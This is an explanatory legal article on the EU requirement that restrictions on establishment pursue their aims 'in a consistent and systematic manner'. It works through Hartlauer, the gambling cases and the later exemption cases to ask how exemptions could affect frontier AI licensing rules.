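# The EU requirement that restrictions be consistent and systematic, and the exemptions in frontier AI rules

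## What must a restriction show under EU law, and what did Hartlauer decide?

Under European Union law, a member state that restricts cross-border business for a public aim must meet the consistency requirement. The restriction counts as suitable for that aim only if the law behind it "genuinely reflects a concern to attain it in a consistent and systematic manner". The European Court of Justice used those words in paragraph 55 of *Hartlauer Handelsgesellschaft mbH v Wiener Landesregierung and Oberösterreichische Landesregierung* (2009), a ruling about dental clinics in Austria, but it had developed the idea earlier in gambling cases. A government that restricts one activity because of the harm it does, but leaves an equally harmful one alone, must explain the difference or it can lose the restriction.

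An under-inclusive rule leaves out some activities that pose the very risk the rule aims to reduce. Most regulation is under-inclusive somewhere, and there is no reason to expect rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to be different. Legislators may exempt military systems or internal deployment, which is the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. They may also apply lighter rules to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. Whether such gaps could make an AI rule unlawful depends on case law about dentists, pharmacies and betting shops, which is hard to understand without knowing the free movement rules it applies.

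### The right to set up in business abroad

The EU treaties guarantee the free movement of goods, services, capital and workers between member states, as well as freedom of establishment, the right to set up and run a business in another member state. Establishment differs from services mainly in its permanence. A German dentist who treats patients in Austria for two weeks is providing a service there, but if she opens a practice, she is exercising freedom of establishment. The EU's 2006 Services Directive, quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Halmer Rechtsanwaltsgesellschaft UG v Rechtsanwaltskammer München* (2024), describes establishment as economic activity "for an indefinite period and through a stable infrastructure". Both individuals and companies have this right, which is now in Article 49 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hartlauer calls it Article 43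 EC because the Lisbon Treaty didn't renumber the articles until later in 2009.

Article 49 prohibits "restrictions", which the European Court of Justice interprets to include any national measure liable to hinder establishment or make it less attractive, even if the measure treats nationals and foreigners alike. A licensing requirement is almost by definition a restriction, because the applicant bears administrative costs and the state reserves the activity for those who meet its conditions.

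In a recent example, a Hungarian decree of 2021 required large producers of sand, gravel and cement who sold above a government reference price to pay the state 90% of the difference. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *European Commission v Hungary* (2026) cites the Commission's count of 340 undertakings in these sectors, only four of which had to pay. Owners from other member states held three of the four. According to the judgment's headnote, Hungary had no justification for the measure.

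Most of these disputes depend on whether the restriction is justified. In *One foot in the grave or one step beyond?*, Hancher and Sauter (2009) reviewed the Court's establishment cases on healthcare and concluded that the Court readily finds a restriction but varies considerably in how strictly it requires the state to justify it.

### Suitability, necessity and the burden of justification

A state can justify a restriction if it passes the four-part test the Court set out in Gebhard (1995). The measure must apply without discrimination and serve an overriding reason in the general interest, such as public health or consumer protection. It must also be suitable for attaining that aim and go no further than necessary to attain it. Lawyers call these last two requirements, together, proportionality review.

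A measure is suitable if it can advance its stated aim, and necessary if no less restrictive measure would achieve that aim equally well. The terms vary between texts. The judgments usually say "appropriate" instead of "suitable". The Services Directive uses the heading "necessity" for the requirement to have an overriding reason, and the heading "proportionality" for both suitability and necessity as defined here.

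Hancher and Sauter discuss a Greek rule on opticians that failed at the necessity step. Greece let only authorised opticians hold opticians' shops, required them to hold at least half the capital, and limited each to two shops. In 2005 the Court found that Greece could have protected its citizens' eyesight just as well by requiring a qualified optician on the staff of every shop. The rule was therefore stricter than necessary, though it may still have helped protect eyesight. A finding of unsuitability, by contrast, means that the measure as designed does not properly pursue its aim.

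Each member state may choose its own level of health protection and how to achieve it, and a strict rule is not disproportionate just because a neighbouring state has a more lenient one. To apply the consistency requirement, courts instead compare what a state restricts with what that same state leaves unrestricted.

Whoever defends a restriction, normally the state, must justify it, and the restriction can fail for lack of evidence. Mondaq's *German Federal Court of Justice Sets the Bar*, a law-firm note, describes a dispute over German price rules for prescription medicines. A Dutch online pharmacy had offered German patients bonuses of up to €9 per purchase, and a Bavarian pharmacists' association won injunctions against it in the lower courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned those decisions because it saw no adequate proof that the price rules were suitable or necessary.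 A trade association was defending the rules, so a lack of evidence can defeat a national rule even in a lawsuit between private parties.

### How a case reaches Luxembourg

The Commission sued Hungary over its mining fee under the procedure for a member state's failure to fulfil its obligations. It sent its first formal letter in April 2022 and brought the action in February 2024, and the Court gave judgment in January 2026.

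Hartlauer reached the Court of Justice by another route, the preliminary reference. A national judge who is unsure what EU law means can pause the case and put a question to the Court. The Court interprets EU law, and the national judge then decides the dispute in light of its answer. The national judge decides whether a reference is needed, and the Court declines only where the question is hypothetical or plainly has nothing to do with the dispute. Austria tried to stop the reference at this stage, arguing that Hartlauer, a company established in Germany, was really the subsidiary of an Austrian firm that had set it up solely to create a cross-border element. The Court still accepted the question.

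Before the judges rule, an Advocate General, an independent adviser at the Court, may publish a non-binding opinion. In this case, the *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Bot delivered on 9 September 2008* (Bot, 2008) was more favourable to Austria than the judges' ruling.

### The clinics and the group practices

Hartlauer wanted to open outpatient dental clinics in Vienna's 21st district and in Wels, a town in Upper Austria. Austrian law classed such clinics as health institutions, which needed authorisation from the provincial government. The authorities could grant it only if there was a "need", judged against the care already available from providers under contract with the sickness funds, Austria's public health insurers. Vienna refused in August 2001 because a medical expert had reported one dental practitioner for every 2,207 inhabitants, which the province considered enough. Upper Austria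 refused in September 2006 after looking at waiting times for appointments.

Dentists who wanted to work together could instead form a group practice, a partnership in which each partner was personally liable and entitled to practise independently. A group practice of any size could be set up without an examination of need.

The needs test stemmed from how Austria pays for dental care. Patients who go to a contracted dentist owe the dentist nothing, since the fund pays directly. Those who go elsewhere pay the bill themselves and generally get back up to 80% of what the fund would have paid a contracted dentist. Hartlauer did not want a contract and sought only patients of the second kind. Austria replied that new clinics would still push contracted dentists out of the market, leaving some regions short of care. It also argued that supply creates its own demand in medicine, so more clinics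 would mean more treatment at the same prices, which the funds would have to reimburse. Hancher and Sauter found it odd to combine these arguments, because if providers can generate their own demand, it is not obvious why a newcomer should hurt the incumbents.

Bot recounts that Austria's constitutional court had already taken conflicting views of the law. In 1992 it held that the law was disproportionate where it protected for-profit private institutions from competition. In 1999 it accepted that the legislature could protect non-profit institutions, provided the protection was proportionate.

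### Why the exemption made the law unsuitable

Much of the judgment favoured Austria. The European Court of Justice accepted both of its aims, a balanced, high-quality medical service open to all and the financial stability of the social security system. The Court had previously allowed states to plan hospital care, and it now said they could plan outpatient care too. It added that prior authorisation might prove indispensable for filling gaps in remote areas and avoiding duplication. Austria was also free to favour its system of contracted care. A law with no exemption for group practices would easily have passed this part of the review.

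In EU consistency cases, the court measures the restricted activity against an exempted one, called the comparator. In Hartlauer, the comparator for the clinics was the group practice. The Court found that group practices generally offered the same treatments as the clinics under the same market conditions. They could have as many practitioners, and their premises and equipment could be similar enough that many patients would not notice which kind of establishment they were in. The one real legal difference was that dentists in a group practice were partners and dentists in a clinic were employees, but nothing in the documents indicated that this had any definite effect on the nature or volume of care.

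The Court then reasoned that if the two kinds of provider are similar in size and services, they can have a similar impact on the market, and so can do equal damage to the position of contracted dentists and to the authorities' planning. This step is central to the decision. The Court judged how alike the providers were by how their activities affect the law's aim, and their legal form mattered only to the extent that it changed that effect.

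On the financial aim, the Court assumed for the sake of argument that uncontrolled clinics would drive up costs, but Austria had not explained why clinics would have that effect and group practices would not. The Court added that clinics might well be cheaper for the public purse than group practices, because several practitioners share installations and equipment. It concluded in paragraph 63 that the legislation did not pursue its aims in a consistent and systematic manner, because it left group practices outside the authorisation system.

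Equivalent potential effects and the lack of an explanation were enough for the Court, which required little evidence of actual harm. The judgment contains no count of Austrian group practices and no estimate of their share of dental care. The Court said only that the providers "may" have comparable features and are "liable" to have equivalent effects. Hartlauer also did not have to prove displacement, the movement of restricted activity into an exempted field because of the restriction. A company like Hartlauer could hardly have moved into group practice, since only qualified practitioners could be partners.

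Bot had looked at much the same material and hesitated. He too thought the exemption seemed inconsistent, and he said he could not understand the reasons for it from either the written procedure or the hearing. But he found the information contradictory. Austria had said at the hearing that group practices faced tight limits on staffing, equipment and premises, whereas the referring court thought their facilities could approach those of a clinic. Group practices could not employ other dentists on a salary, and their surgery might be less demanding than a clinic's. He would have sent the matter back for the national court to establish whether group practices and clinics competed in the same market, and then to judge whether the restriction was suitable. The Court instead settled the point itself, treating the lack of explanation as Austria's failure to justify its law. That is probably the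 most uncomfortable part of the case for any government defending an exemption.

The Court objected to the mismatch between the law's aim and its reach, not to discrimination in the usual sense. Hancher and Sauter call the treatment of group practices "a clear form of discrimination", but it was undisputed before the Court that the authorisation system did not discriminate by nationality. An Austrian company wanting to open a clinic would have faced the same test. Elsewhere in their paper, Hancher and Sauter better describe the Court's reasoning as a "process oriented approach to proportionality". The Court takes a government's objective as given and asks whether the government pursues it coherently.

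The court decided the case on suitability alone. It set out suitability and necessity together at paragraph 44, but then considered only whether the Austrian rules were "appropriate", and concluded at paragraph 71 that they were not. It never asked whether a milder form of planning would have worked as well. Hancher and Sauter list Hartlauer among the cases applying a strict least-restrictive-means test, but the structure of the judgment does not support that. A state cannot answer a finding of inconsistency by proving that no milder measure exists, because that proof concerns necessity, which the court does not reach once a measure fails on suitability. The finding also does not require the state to deregulate. Austria could remove the inconsistency by exempting the clinics from the needs test or by applying the test to group practices too, and it later amended its law.

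### The authorities' discretion

The European Court of Justice found other defects besides the exemption. It said that a system of prior authorisation must rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that applicants can know in advance, so that officials' discretion over a treaty right is limited. The only condition in the Austrian legislation was "need", which the provinces interpreted differently. Vienna counted patients per dentist but had never set or announced the number at which need would end. Upper Austria relied on waiting times reported by local dentists, who were potential direct competitors of the clinic applying for authorisation.

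The Court looked at how the provinces actually reached their decisions, and found that an applicant could learn very little from the published list of factors about whether it would get a licence. Bot had seen nothing wrong, and his reading is reasonable on paper. The legislation was public and listed the factors that the authorities had to consider, the authorities gave reasons for both refusals, and Hartlauer had been able to challenge them in court.

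The reasoning in Hartlauer indicates that either defect alone would have been enough for Austria to lose, even though the operative part of the judgment joins the two with an "and". Paragraph 55 makes consistency a condition of suitability, and paragraph 64 makes adequate criteria a condition for justifying any prior authorisation scheme.

A licensing scheme can therefore fail because of what it covers or how officials run it, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Suppose a member state required frontier AI developers to obtain a licence, granted it only to models that were "safe enough", never published the threshold, and asked rival developers for their views on each application. That scheme would combine the faults found in Vienna and Upper Austria, even if it covered every developer. Publishing the threshold and no longer consulting rivals would fix those faults. But if the state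 had also exempted a group of developers whose models posed the same danger, it would still have to explain the difference in treatment, which Austria could not do.

The Services Directive adds further conditions for the services it covers. Under the provisions reproduced in the European Court of Justice's Halmer judgment, a state may require authorisation only where a less restrictive measure would not be enough, in particular because a later inspection would come too late to be effective. Bot noted that the directive also forbids states from making access to a service depend on a case-by-case economic test. The directive does not cover healthcare, so the judges had to examine Austria's needs test under the treaty alone.

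## How did gambling cases create the consistency requirement?

The Court used wording against Austria's clinic law that it had developed over the previous ten years, mostly in betting cases. Governments restrict gambling because it impoverishes some players and attracts fraudsters, but many also run lotteries, license casinos and spend the proceeds. When the authorities close a betting shop because betting is dangerous, the bookmaker can respond that the state advertises its own lottery.

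The Court at first rejected this argument. In Schindler (1994) it accepted a British ban on large lotteries even though Britain still allowed football pools and bingo. It thought those games were too different from large lotteries in their rules and organisation to be comparable. It also left national authorities wide latitude to decide what protecting players and public order required in their own society.

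### Zenatti: a genuine reduction in gambling

Diego Zenatti worked in Italy as a go-between for a licensed London bookmaker. He sent customers' betting forms to London by fax or over the internet. In April 1997 the Verona police authority ordered him to stop. Italian law generally prohibited betting but allowed it on events run by two bodies, the national Olympic committee (CONI) and a horse-breeding union. Both had to spend the money on approved uses, such as sports facilities in poor regions.

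Britain had banned large lotteries outright, whereas Italy allowed a few chosen operators to take bets. In *Questore di Verona v Diego Zenatti* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the lack of a total ban did not by itself show that Italy's stated aims were a pretence (paragraph 35). It accepted that a state may reasonably prefer to confine gambling to a few operators it controls. But the Court added a condition, taken from its Advocate General (paragraph 36). The law must have reflected from the outset a concern for "a genuine diminution in gambling opportunities", and money for good causes may be a welcome side effect of the policy but not the real reason for it.

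In paragraph 37, the Court left the Italian court to determine whether the legislation was genuinely directed at its aims, but gave it little guidance on how to tell. Any government can say that it worries about gambling, and most probably do worry about it.

### Gambelli: the state that encourages betting

The next Italian case involved Stanley, a British bookmaker that took bets in Italy through local agencies, which forwarded them over the internet. Italy prosecuted the people behind the agencies, who faced up to a year in prison. Its government confirmed at the hearing that an Italian who used a credit card to bet from home with a foreign bookmaker was also committing an offence. The defendants used Zenatti against the state, arguing that Italy could not be trying to reduce gambling because it was widening the range of legal bets and making them easier to place in order to collect more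 tax.

Nine governments and the European Commission replied by citing the earlier judgments. Portugal was unusually frank in arguing that states needed gambling revenue to pay for social, cultural and sporting policies. The Court answered, at paragraph 61, that a loss of tax revenue does not entitle a state to restrict free movement.

In its Gambelli ruling of November 2003, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that gambling restrictions must "limit betting activities in a consistent and systematic manner" (paragraph 67). It treated this as part of what makes a restriction suitable. The Italian court had already found, in the preparatory papers for an amending law, that the state was substantially expanding betting to raise funds while protecting CONI's licensees. The Court therefore held that authorities that "incite and encourage" people to bet, to the benefit of the public purse,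 cannot invoke the need to reduce betting opportunities to justify restricting others (paragraph 69).

The same conduct was also relevant to whether the restrictions were necessary. At paragraph 72, the Court told the Italian judge to consider whether it was disproportionate to punish someone for betting from home, especially where licensed national bodies were encouraging people to bet.

The formula in Hartlauer combines the genuine "concern" from paragraph 36 of Zenatti with the "consistent and systematic manner" from paragraph 67 of Gambelli. The Court only had to replace the aim in those two Italian cases, reducing gambling, with whatever aim the law in question pursues.

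### Placanica: the aim decides what is consistent

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Placanica* (2007) shows that a state does not always have to choose between restricting gambling and promoting it, as *Gambelli* suggests when read on its own. Three men were being prosecuted for allegedly breaking the Italian rules on collecting bets, in circumstances much like those in *Zenatti* and *Gambelli*. This time the Court looked separately at another of the state's aims, keeping criminals and fraudsters from exploiting gambling.

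Under that aim, a state may do things that would undermine a policy of reducing gambling. At paragraph 55 the Court reasoned that a state can fight illegal bookmakers by drawing their customers to legal ones that it can supervise. Customers will move only if the legal operators are both reliable and attractive. The state may therefore need to let them offer a wide range of games, advertise to some extent and use new ways of reaching players. The Court called this policy "controlled expansion" and held that it could be consistent with the aim of channelling gambling into supervised businesses.

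Suppose a state-licensed bookmaker advertises new bets on posters. If the law is meant to reduce gambling, the posters are evidence that the state is not serious about that aim. But they may help if the law is meant to draw gamblers away from illegal betting shops. A judge therefore has to decide what the law is for before asking whether it is consistent. This gives a government struggling to defend its law an incentive to change its stated aim from preventing addiction to fighting crime.

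The Court of Justice of the European Union guards against this by asking for evidence. In *Ladbrokes v Sporttotalisator* (2010), a Dutch case about an exclusive licence, the Court accepted that a law can aim to curb both addiction and fraud. Such a law can be consistent even if the licence holder introduces new games and advertises, provided that the law actually contributes to those aims. But the Court explained in its press release on the case that the national judge must check whether illegal gambling may be a problem in the Netherlands and whether more legal gambling would probably solve it. If the state is expanding gambling mainly to raise money, its policy is not consistent.

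### The German monopolies

In *Markus Stoß* (8 September 2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied these ideas to Germany, where the federal state and the Länder, the regional states, share power over gambling. Shop owners in Hesse and Baden-Württemberg had taken sports bets for bookmakers licensed in Austria, Britain, Malta and Gibraltar. The authorities ordered them to stop within a week or two or face a €10,000 fine. Both Länder reserved sports betting and lotteries to public monopolies to prevent addiction and stop people from squandering money. Yet private companies with a licence could run horse-race betting, casinos and slot machines, and the referring German courts believed that slot machines and casino games were more addictive than sports betting.

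The shop owners' case looked at least as strong as Hartlauer's. In Austria the exempted group practices could do as much damage as the clinics, while in Germany some games outside the monopoly were apparently more harmful than those inside it. The Court still held, at paragraph 96, that a monopoly is not unsuitable merely because different games fall under different legal regimes. All 13 governments that submitted observations had pointed out that games of chance differ in the size of stakes and winnings, the number of players, how often people can play and whether they must be there in person, and the Court called this undisputed. It also recalled, at paragraph 93, that a court should in principle examine each restriction separately, so a state does not need a single policy covering every kind of gambling.

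The German monopolies got into trouble because of what the authorities were doing with the other games. The referring courts had found that:

- the monopoly holder was running intensive lottery campaigns that dwelt on the good causes the profits paid for, so that maximising those profits seemed to be becoming an end in itself;
- the authorities tolerated new casino games on the internet;
- the rules for slot machines outside casinos had recently become looser, with more machines allowed per restaurant or arcade, shorter games and higher permitted losses.

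The Court held at paragraph 106 that the referring courts could legitimately conclude from such findings that the monopoly could "no longer be effectively pursued" as a means of preventing addiction.

The authorities can no longer achieve the aim through the monopoly, because the players it keeps away from private bookmakers can find a growing supply of riskier games elsewhere.

The ruling is cautious. Under paragraph 107, a national court "may legitimately be led to consider" the monopoly unsuitable if it finds "at the same time" that the monopoly holder advertises to stimulate gambling, that private operators may offer other games, and that the authorities are expanding or tolerating the expansion of games with a higher risk of addiction. The Court did not explain what should happen if only some of these findings are present. The press office of the Court of Justice of the European Union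 was much blunter, and headlined *The public monopoly of the organisation of sporting bets and lotteries* (2010) with the unqualified statement that the German monopoly does not pursue its objective consistently.

That press release also covers the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Carmen Media Group Ltd v Land Schleswig-Holstein and Innenminister des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2010), decided the same day. Carmen Media held a Gibraltar licence that let it take sports bets only from abroad, and its case was against another Land with a betting monopoly. There too, private operators could offer other games of chance. The headnote to Stoß lists advertising by the monopoly holder among the issues, but the headnote to Carmen Media does not, so a state probably cannot save an inconsistent monopoly merely by ending that advertising.

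### What the authorities do in practice

A government that drafts its law carefully can still fail the test. At paragraph 98 of Stoß, the Court told national judges to look at "the actual rules for applying" a restriction when they decide whether it genuinely serves its aim. Much of the evidence against the German monopolies came from outside the monopoly legislation, from advertising campaigns and the authorities' attitude to online casinos. The Court considered what the authorities tolerated as well as what they actively promoted. If a government has power over a riskier activity and lets it grow, a court may therefore treat that inaction as evidence against the restriction.

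The Court also accepted the channelling argument from Placanica in cases about addiction. At paragraph 102 it accepted that some advertising may steer people towards a monopoly whose games the state has designed to be less harmful. This blurs the division between the two aims, since a state that wants less addiction may now advertise gambling too. Under paragraph 103, the advertising must be measured and confined to what is needed to bring players to the authorised games. It may not trivialise gambling, make it look respectable because the profits go to good causes, or tempt people with the prospect of big wins.

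The Stuttgart court had suggested that a national monopoly was pointless when anyone could bet on a foreign website. The Court disagreed at paragraphs 84 to 87, reasoning that a state keeps the right to apply its rules online even if some operators are hard to reach. The German authorities' difficulty with bookmakers abroad therefore did not count against the monopoly the way their tolerance of online casino games did.

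Neither Land had commissioned a study of gambling addiction before setting up its monopoly, but the Court held at paragraph 72 that this did not in itself make the monopoly unlawful. The state must still give the reviewing court all the evidence needed to show that the restriction is proportionate. The shop owners asked the Court to reopen the hearing after German newspapers reported that someone appeared to have manipulated a 2009 study on the risks of sports betting, which the Länder had ordered. The Court refused, partly because assessing the facts was a matter for the national courts.

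### Does the Court leave too much to national judges?

Hojnik (2018), in *Online Gambling under EU Law*, criticised this division of labour, calling the Court's approach "casuistic" and unsatisfactory. She questioned whether it gives national courts clear enough guidance for the growing number of cases before them. The Italian litigation supports her criticism. Italy's betting rules led to major judgments in 1999, 2003 and 2007, and in both Zenatti and Gambelli the Court sent the decisive question back to the Italian judge. The Court did the same with the German courts in Stoß. Italy had objected there that only the German courts could verify whether the monopolies were consistent. The Court rejected the objection and answered the question, but still left the verification to them.

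Two national courts could hear similar evidence about slot machines and lottery posters and reach opposite conclusions without either plainly misreading the Court of Justice. For a business, this can mean years of litigation with no certain result.

A judge can decide whether a state's gambling restrictions are consistent without taking any view on the morality of betting, because the test is whether the state keeps to the level of protection it chose. The usual defence of deferring to states on consistency is that gambling is a special subject, which the EU has not harmonised and on which member states disagree for moral, religious and cultural reasons. At paragraph 76 of Stoß, the Court held that member states may therefore each decide, on "their own scale of values", what protection their consumers need. This is a better reason for letting one country ban what its neighbour licenses than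 for deferring on consistency.

A better defence of the referrals is that consistency often depends on facts. A court in Stuttgart can take evidence about how many slot machines the local arcades have and what the lottery posters look like, and judges in Luxembourg are poorly placed to do so. Paragraph 46 of Stoß relies on this separation of functions. But Hartlauer was a preliminary reference too, and there the Court settled the disputed point itself. The procedure alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the political sensitivity of gambling probably accounts for some of it.

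### The judgments of 2026

Recent gambling litigation is often about who bears the losses after illegal play. According to the Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning tort liability for unlicensed online gambling* (2026), the Court's Wunner judgment of 15 January 2026 dealt with tort liability for an unlicensed online provider. In March, before the judges had ruled, an Advocate General gave an opinion in a German case involving Tipico, a bookmaker that also featured in Stoß. The Advocate General proposed that German courts should release Tipico from certain civil-law consequences where the authorities had given it assurances (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

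A judgment of 16 April 2026, *European Lotto and Betting and Deutsche Lotto- und Sportwetten*, bears directly on consistency. Between June 2019 and July 2021, a player living in Germany lost money to two companies licensed in Malta, on online slot machines and bets on the results of lottery draws. At the time, Germany generally prohibited online gambling but allowed sports betting, horse-race betting and certain lotteries. The player assigned his claims to another company, which sued the operators in Malta to recover the stakes. The operators replied that the German ban was unlawful.

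The Court upheld this kind of ban. It reasoned that the exemptions do not affect the law's ability to achieve its objective, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026). Sports betting appeals to a smaller group of players, who can bet only as often as there are events to bet on, whereas online casino games are available almost without limit and are liable to attract every section of the public, particularly the young. *Online games of chance* (2026), the Court's press release on the case, gives a similar reason for letting states treat physical establishments more leniently. A person gambling online is alone and anonymous, can play at any hour and has nobody nearby to intervene.

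The outcome differs from Stoß, but the test appears to be the same. In the earlier case, Germany had reserved sports betting to a monopoly while letting private companies offer the more addictive slot machines. By 2019 it allowed sports betting online and banned online slot machines, so the exempted game was now the less dangerous one. In a bigger change, the Court compared the games itself instead of leaving the assessment to the national judges as it had in Stoß, possibly because the referring court was Maltese and had to judge German law.

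Demand for online slot machines gave the operators a serious argument. One of Germany's aims was to steer players away from illegal markets, and under Placanica that may require attractive legal alternatives. A complete ban on a popular game might send its players to illegal sites. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that considerable demand is not enough to show that a prohibition is inconsistent. An operator with better evidence, such as figures showing that the ban had enlarged the illegal market, might still succeed, but operators must prove more than a reader of Placanica might expect.

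Germany replaced the ban with a system of prior approval on 1 July 2021. The Court held that this reform did not in itself affect the consistency of the earlier law, because moving from prohibition to licensing can be part of a policy of controlled expansion. A contrary ruling would have helped the operators argue that the ban had never been needed. It would also have given governments a reason to keep old bans, since relaxing one could have exposed them to claims about the years before the change.

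## Which exemptions defeat a restriction, and which do courts accept?

In the gambling judgment of April 2026, Germany's ban on online slot machines survived because the sports betting that Germany allowed was less dangerous. Outside gambling, governments have defended exemptions on other grounds, such as the property rights of a dead pharmacist's family or the impracticality of sending freight by rail over short distances, and some have offered no defence. Hancher and Sauter reviewed the healthcare cases in 2009 and found that the Court had so far applied the justifications for restricting establishment liberally. States lost mainly where their regulation was incoherent enough to be challenged on that ground.

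### Exemptions without an explanation

Corporación Dermoestética, a Spanish cosmetic surgery company, wanted to advertise on Canale 5, a national television channel in Italy. In October 2005 it hired an agency and paid €2,000 in advance. The agency then said that Italian law prohibited the broadcasts, offered slots on local stations instead and refused to return the money. A 1992 law barred private clinics from advertising on national television but allowed them to advertise in newspapers and telephone directories and on local radio and television, provided that they had authorisation and spent no more than 5% of the previous year's declared income.

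In *Corporación Dermoestética SA v To Me Group Advertising Media* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted that public health can justify rules on television advertising for medical treatment. But Italy banned these advertisements on national television while permitting them on local television. In one sentence at paragraph 39, the Court found this to be an inconsistency "which the Italian Government has not attempted to justify", and held that the rules therefore could not properly attain their aim.

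An advertisement can persuade a viewer to have unnecessary surgery whether it airs on a national or a local channel. Italy could have argued that a national campaign reaches far more people, or that a regional authority can more easily check the claims of a clinic that advertises nearby. The Court might have rejected both arguments, but Italy gave no reason for the distinction, so the case doesn't settle whether a state may ever treat national and local advertising differently.

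Italy offered no more justification in the European Court of Justice's *Attanasio Group Srl v Comune di Carbognano* (2010). The Lazio region required at least three kilometres between service stations on provincial roads. While the municipality of Caprarola was handling Attanasio's application to build a station, the municipality of Carbognano permitted another company to build one nearby, so Caprarola could not approve Attanasio's. The referring court identified road safety, health and the environment as possible aims of the rule. The Italian government defended none of these aims and argued only that the rule no longer applied, because a national law of 2008 had abolished minimum distances.

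The rule covered only new stations. Two old stations a kilometre apart could stay where they were indefinitely, though they presumably posed the same danger to drivers as two new ones. Applying the rule to them would have meant, for example, relocating them gradually. The Court agreed with the referring court that leaving them out "casts doubt on the consistency of the rule" (paragraph 53), but it was more cautious than in Dermoestética and left the final verification to the Italian judges. On necessity, it added that municipalities already had to check every proposed station against planning, environmental and road safety law, so a fixed minimum distance appeared to go further than Lazio needed.

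Legislators often exempt existing businesses because moving or closing them is expensive, and under Attanasio, not every such rule is inconsistent. Lazio might have relied on that expense and set a date by which old stations had to comply, but it set no date, and Italy gave no reason for the exemption. On consumer protection, the Court remarked that keeping new operators out seemed to favour those already in the market without bringing consumers any real benefit.

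Italy had passed laws against both kinds of restriction before the Court ruled, which may be why its government resisted so little. The two judgments are therefore better evidence of what a government loses by staying silent than of how the Court treats an exemption that a government seriously defends.

### One age limit with three possible aims

Domnica Petersen, a German dentist, turned 68 in April 2007. At the end of June she lost her authorisation to work as a "panel dentist", treating patients under the statutory health insurance scheme, because German law set 68 as the maximum age for that work. She could still practise privately, but the scheme covered 90% of the population. She challenged the age limit under Directive 2000/78, which prohibits age discrimination in employment. The case did not concern free movement, but the European Court of Justice still applied the formula from Hartlauer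 in *Domnica Petersen v Berufungsausschuss für Zahnärzte für den Bezirk Westfalen-Lippe* (2010).

The purpose of the age limit was uncertain. The legislature had introduced it in 1992, together with admission quotas based on regional demand, to contain the cost of a growing number of practitioners. It abolished the quotas for dentists from January 2007 but kept the age limit. The Federal Social Court thought the limit shared out work between generations, while the Federal Constitutional Court thought it protected patients from older dentists whose performance had declined. At the hearing, the government said Germany had kept the limit for an observation period, to see whether the oversupply of dental care had ended. The Court of Justice told the national court to find out why Germany had kept the limit, and meanwhile examined all three possible aims.

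The limit had four exceptions. Dentists over 68 could treat panel patients in areas with a shortage of dentists, and could stand in for colleagues who were ill, on leave or in training. Those who had joined the scheme before 1993 could stay until they had completed 20 years in it. Outside the scheme, dentists could practise at any age.

If the aim was to protect patients from ageing dentists, the exceptions for shortages and absent colleagues were consistent with it, because without them some patients might have had no dentist at all. The 20-year exception mainly helped dentists from the former East Germany to earn a pension. The Court accepted it because it covered a precisely defined group and would end after 20 years at most. But the freedom to practise outside the scheme defeated an age limit with that aim, since a dentist whose skills have declined is no safer for private patients. That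 exemption had no end date and potentially covered every dentist. Although the Court had no figures, it thought the exemption likely to affect "a not inconsiderable number of patients".

If the aim was to protect the scheme's finances, the same exemption did not defeat the restriction (paragraph 63). The state has no financial responsibility for private dentistry, so older dentists who work privately don't add to its costs. Austria had offered no such explanation in Hartlauer. The exemption was also compatible with making room for young dentists, since an older private dentist does not take up a place on the panel. For that aim, however, the national court had to check that there were too many panel dentists, or at least a latent risk of too many.

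A government in Germany's position has an incentive to choose whichever aim fits its exemptions, as governments did in the gambling cases. The Court limits this by requiring the national court to identify the state's actual reason for keeping the measure, and by accepting only some reasons. It accepted saving money as an aim in Petersen because serious financial harm to the insurance scheme could endanger healthcare. In a later case about compulsory retirement, the Court stressed that budgetary considerations alone cannot be a legitimate aim, according to XpertHR's *ECJ considers justification of compulsory retirement at 65 in German context*.

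Petersen also departs from the usual division between suitability and necessity. The directive allows measures that are "necessary" to protect health, and the Court considered consistency when assessing necessity (paragraph 53). It still quoted Hartlauer for the rule that a measure must be consistent to be suitable, so the difference appears to come more from the directive's wording than from the substance of the test.

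### Exceptions with limits or reasons

Ten weeks after *Hartlauer*, in *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes and Others* (2009), the European Court of Justice upheld a German law that, with several exceptions, allowed only pharmacists to own and operate pharmacies. In 2006 the Saarland ministry had nevertheless licensed DocMorris, a Dutch mail-order company, to run a branch in Saarbrücken on condition that it employed a pharmacist to manage it. Several pharmacists and their associations sued.

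The law aimed to secure a reliable supply of good-quality medicines. Pharmacists want to make a profit like anyone else, but the Court accepted that their training, experience and professional responsibility temper that interest. An outside owner might press its employed pharmacists to sell off old stock or promote its own products. At paragraph 30, the Court added that a state may act before a health risk becomes fully apparent. DocMorris and the European Commission argued that Germany was inconsistent, because it let some non-pharmacists run pharmacies and let pharmacists run branches they could not manage in person.

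The exception for heirs was the hardest to defend. When a pharmacist died, relatives who were not pharmacists could keep the business for up to 12 months with a qualified pharmacist in charge. DocMorris was proposing much the same arrangement, but a permanent one. The Court accepted the exception because the family had legitimate property interests, a pharmacist remained responsible, and the heirs had to transfer the business within the 12 months.

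Hospitals could also run internal pharmacies. The Court reasoned that these supply the hospital, not the general public, and that an institution providing medical care has no evident interest in profiting at its patients' expense. The second point is more persuasive, because a bad medicine would harm hospital patients as much as anyone else.

Finally, a pharmacist could open up to three branches, but only in the same or a neighbouring district, and had to appoint a responsible pharmacist for each. This hardly departed from the ownership rule, since a pharmacist still owned every branch and set its commercial policy.

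DocMorris and the Commission also cited the Greek opticians case, in which the Court had found that Greece could protect eyesight without reserving shops for opticians. The Court distinguished that case at paragraph 60 because selling medicines carries different risks from selling spectacles. Patients who take medicine unnecessarily or incorrectly may suffer serious harm without realising it at the time, and unjustified sales of medicines waste far more public money than unjustified sales of spectacles.

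A state may also grant exceptions case by case. The German Land of Hesse retired its civil servants at 65 but could keep them on for up to a year at a time, until 68 at the latest, according to agediscrimination.info's *Fuchs and anor v Land Hessen*. The retirement rule was meant to balance the ages of staff and encourage the recruitment and promotion of younger people. Two prosecutors applied to stay, and the ministry refused because keeping them was not in the interests of the service.

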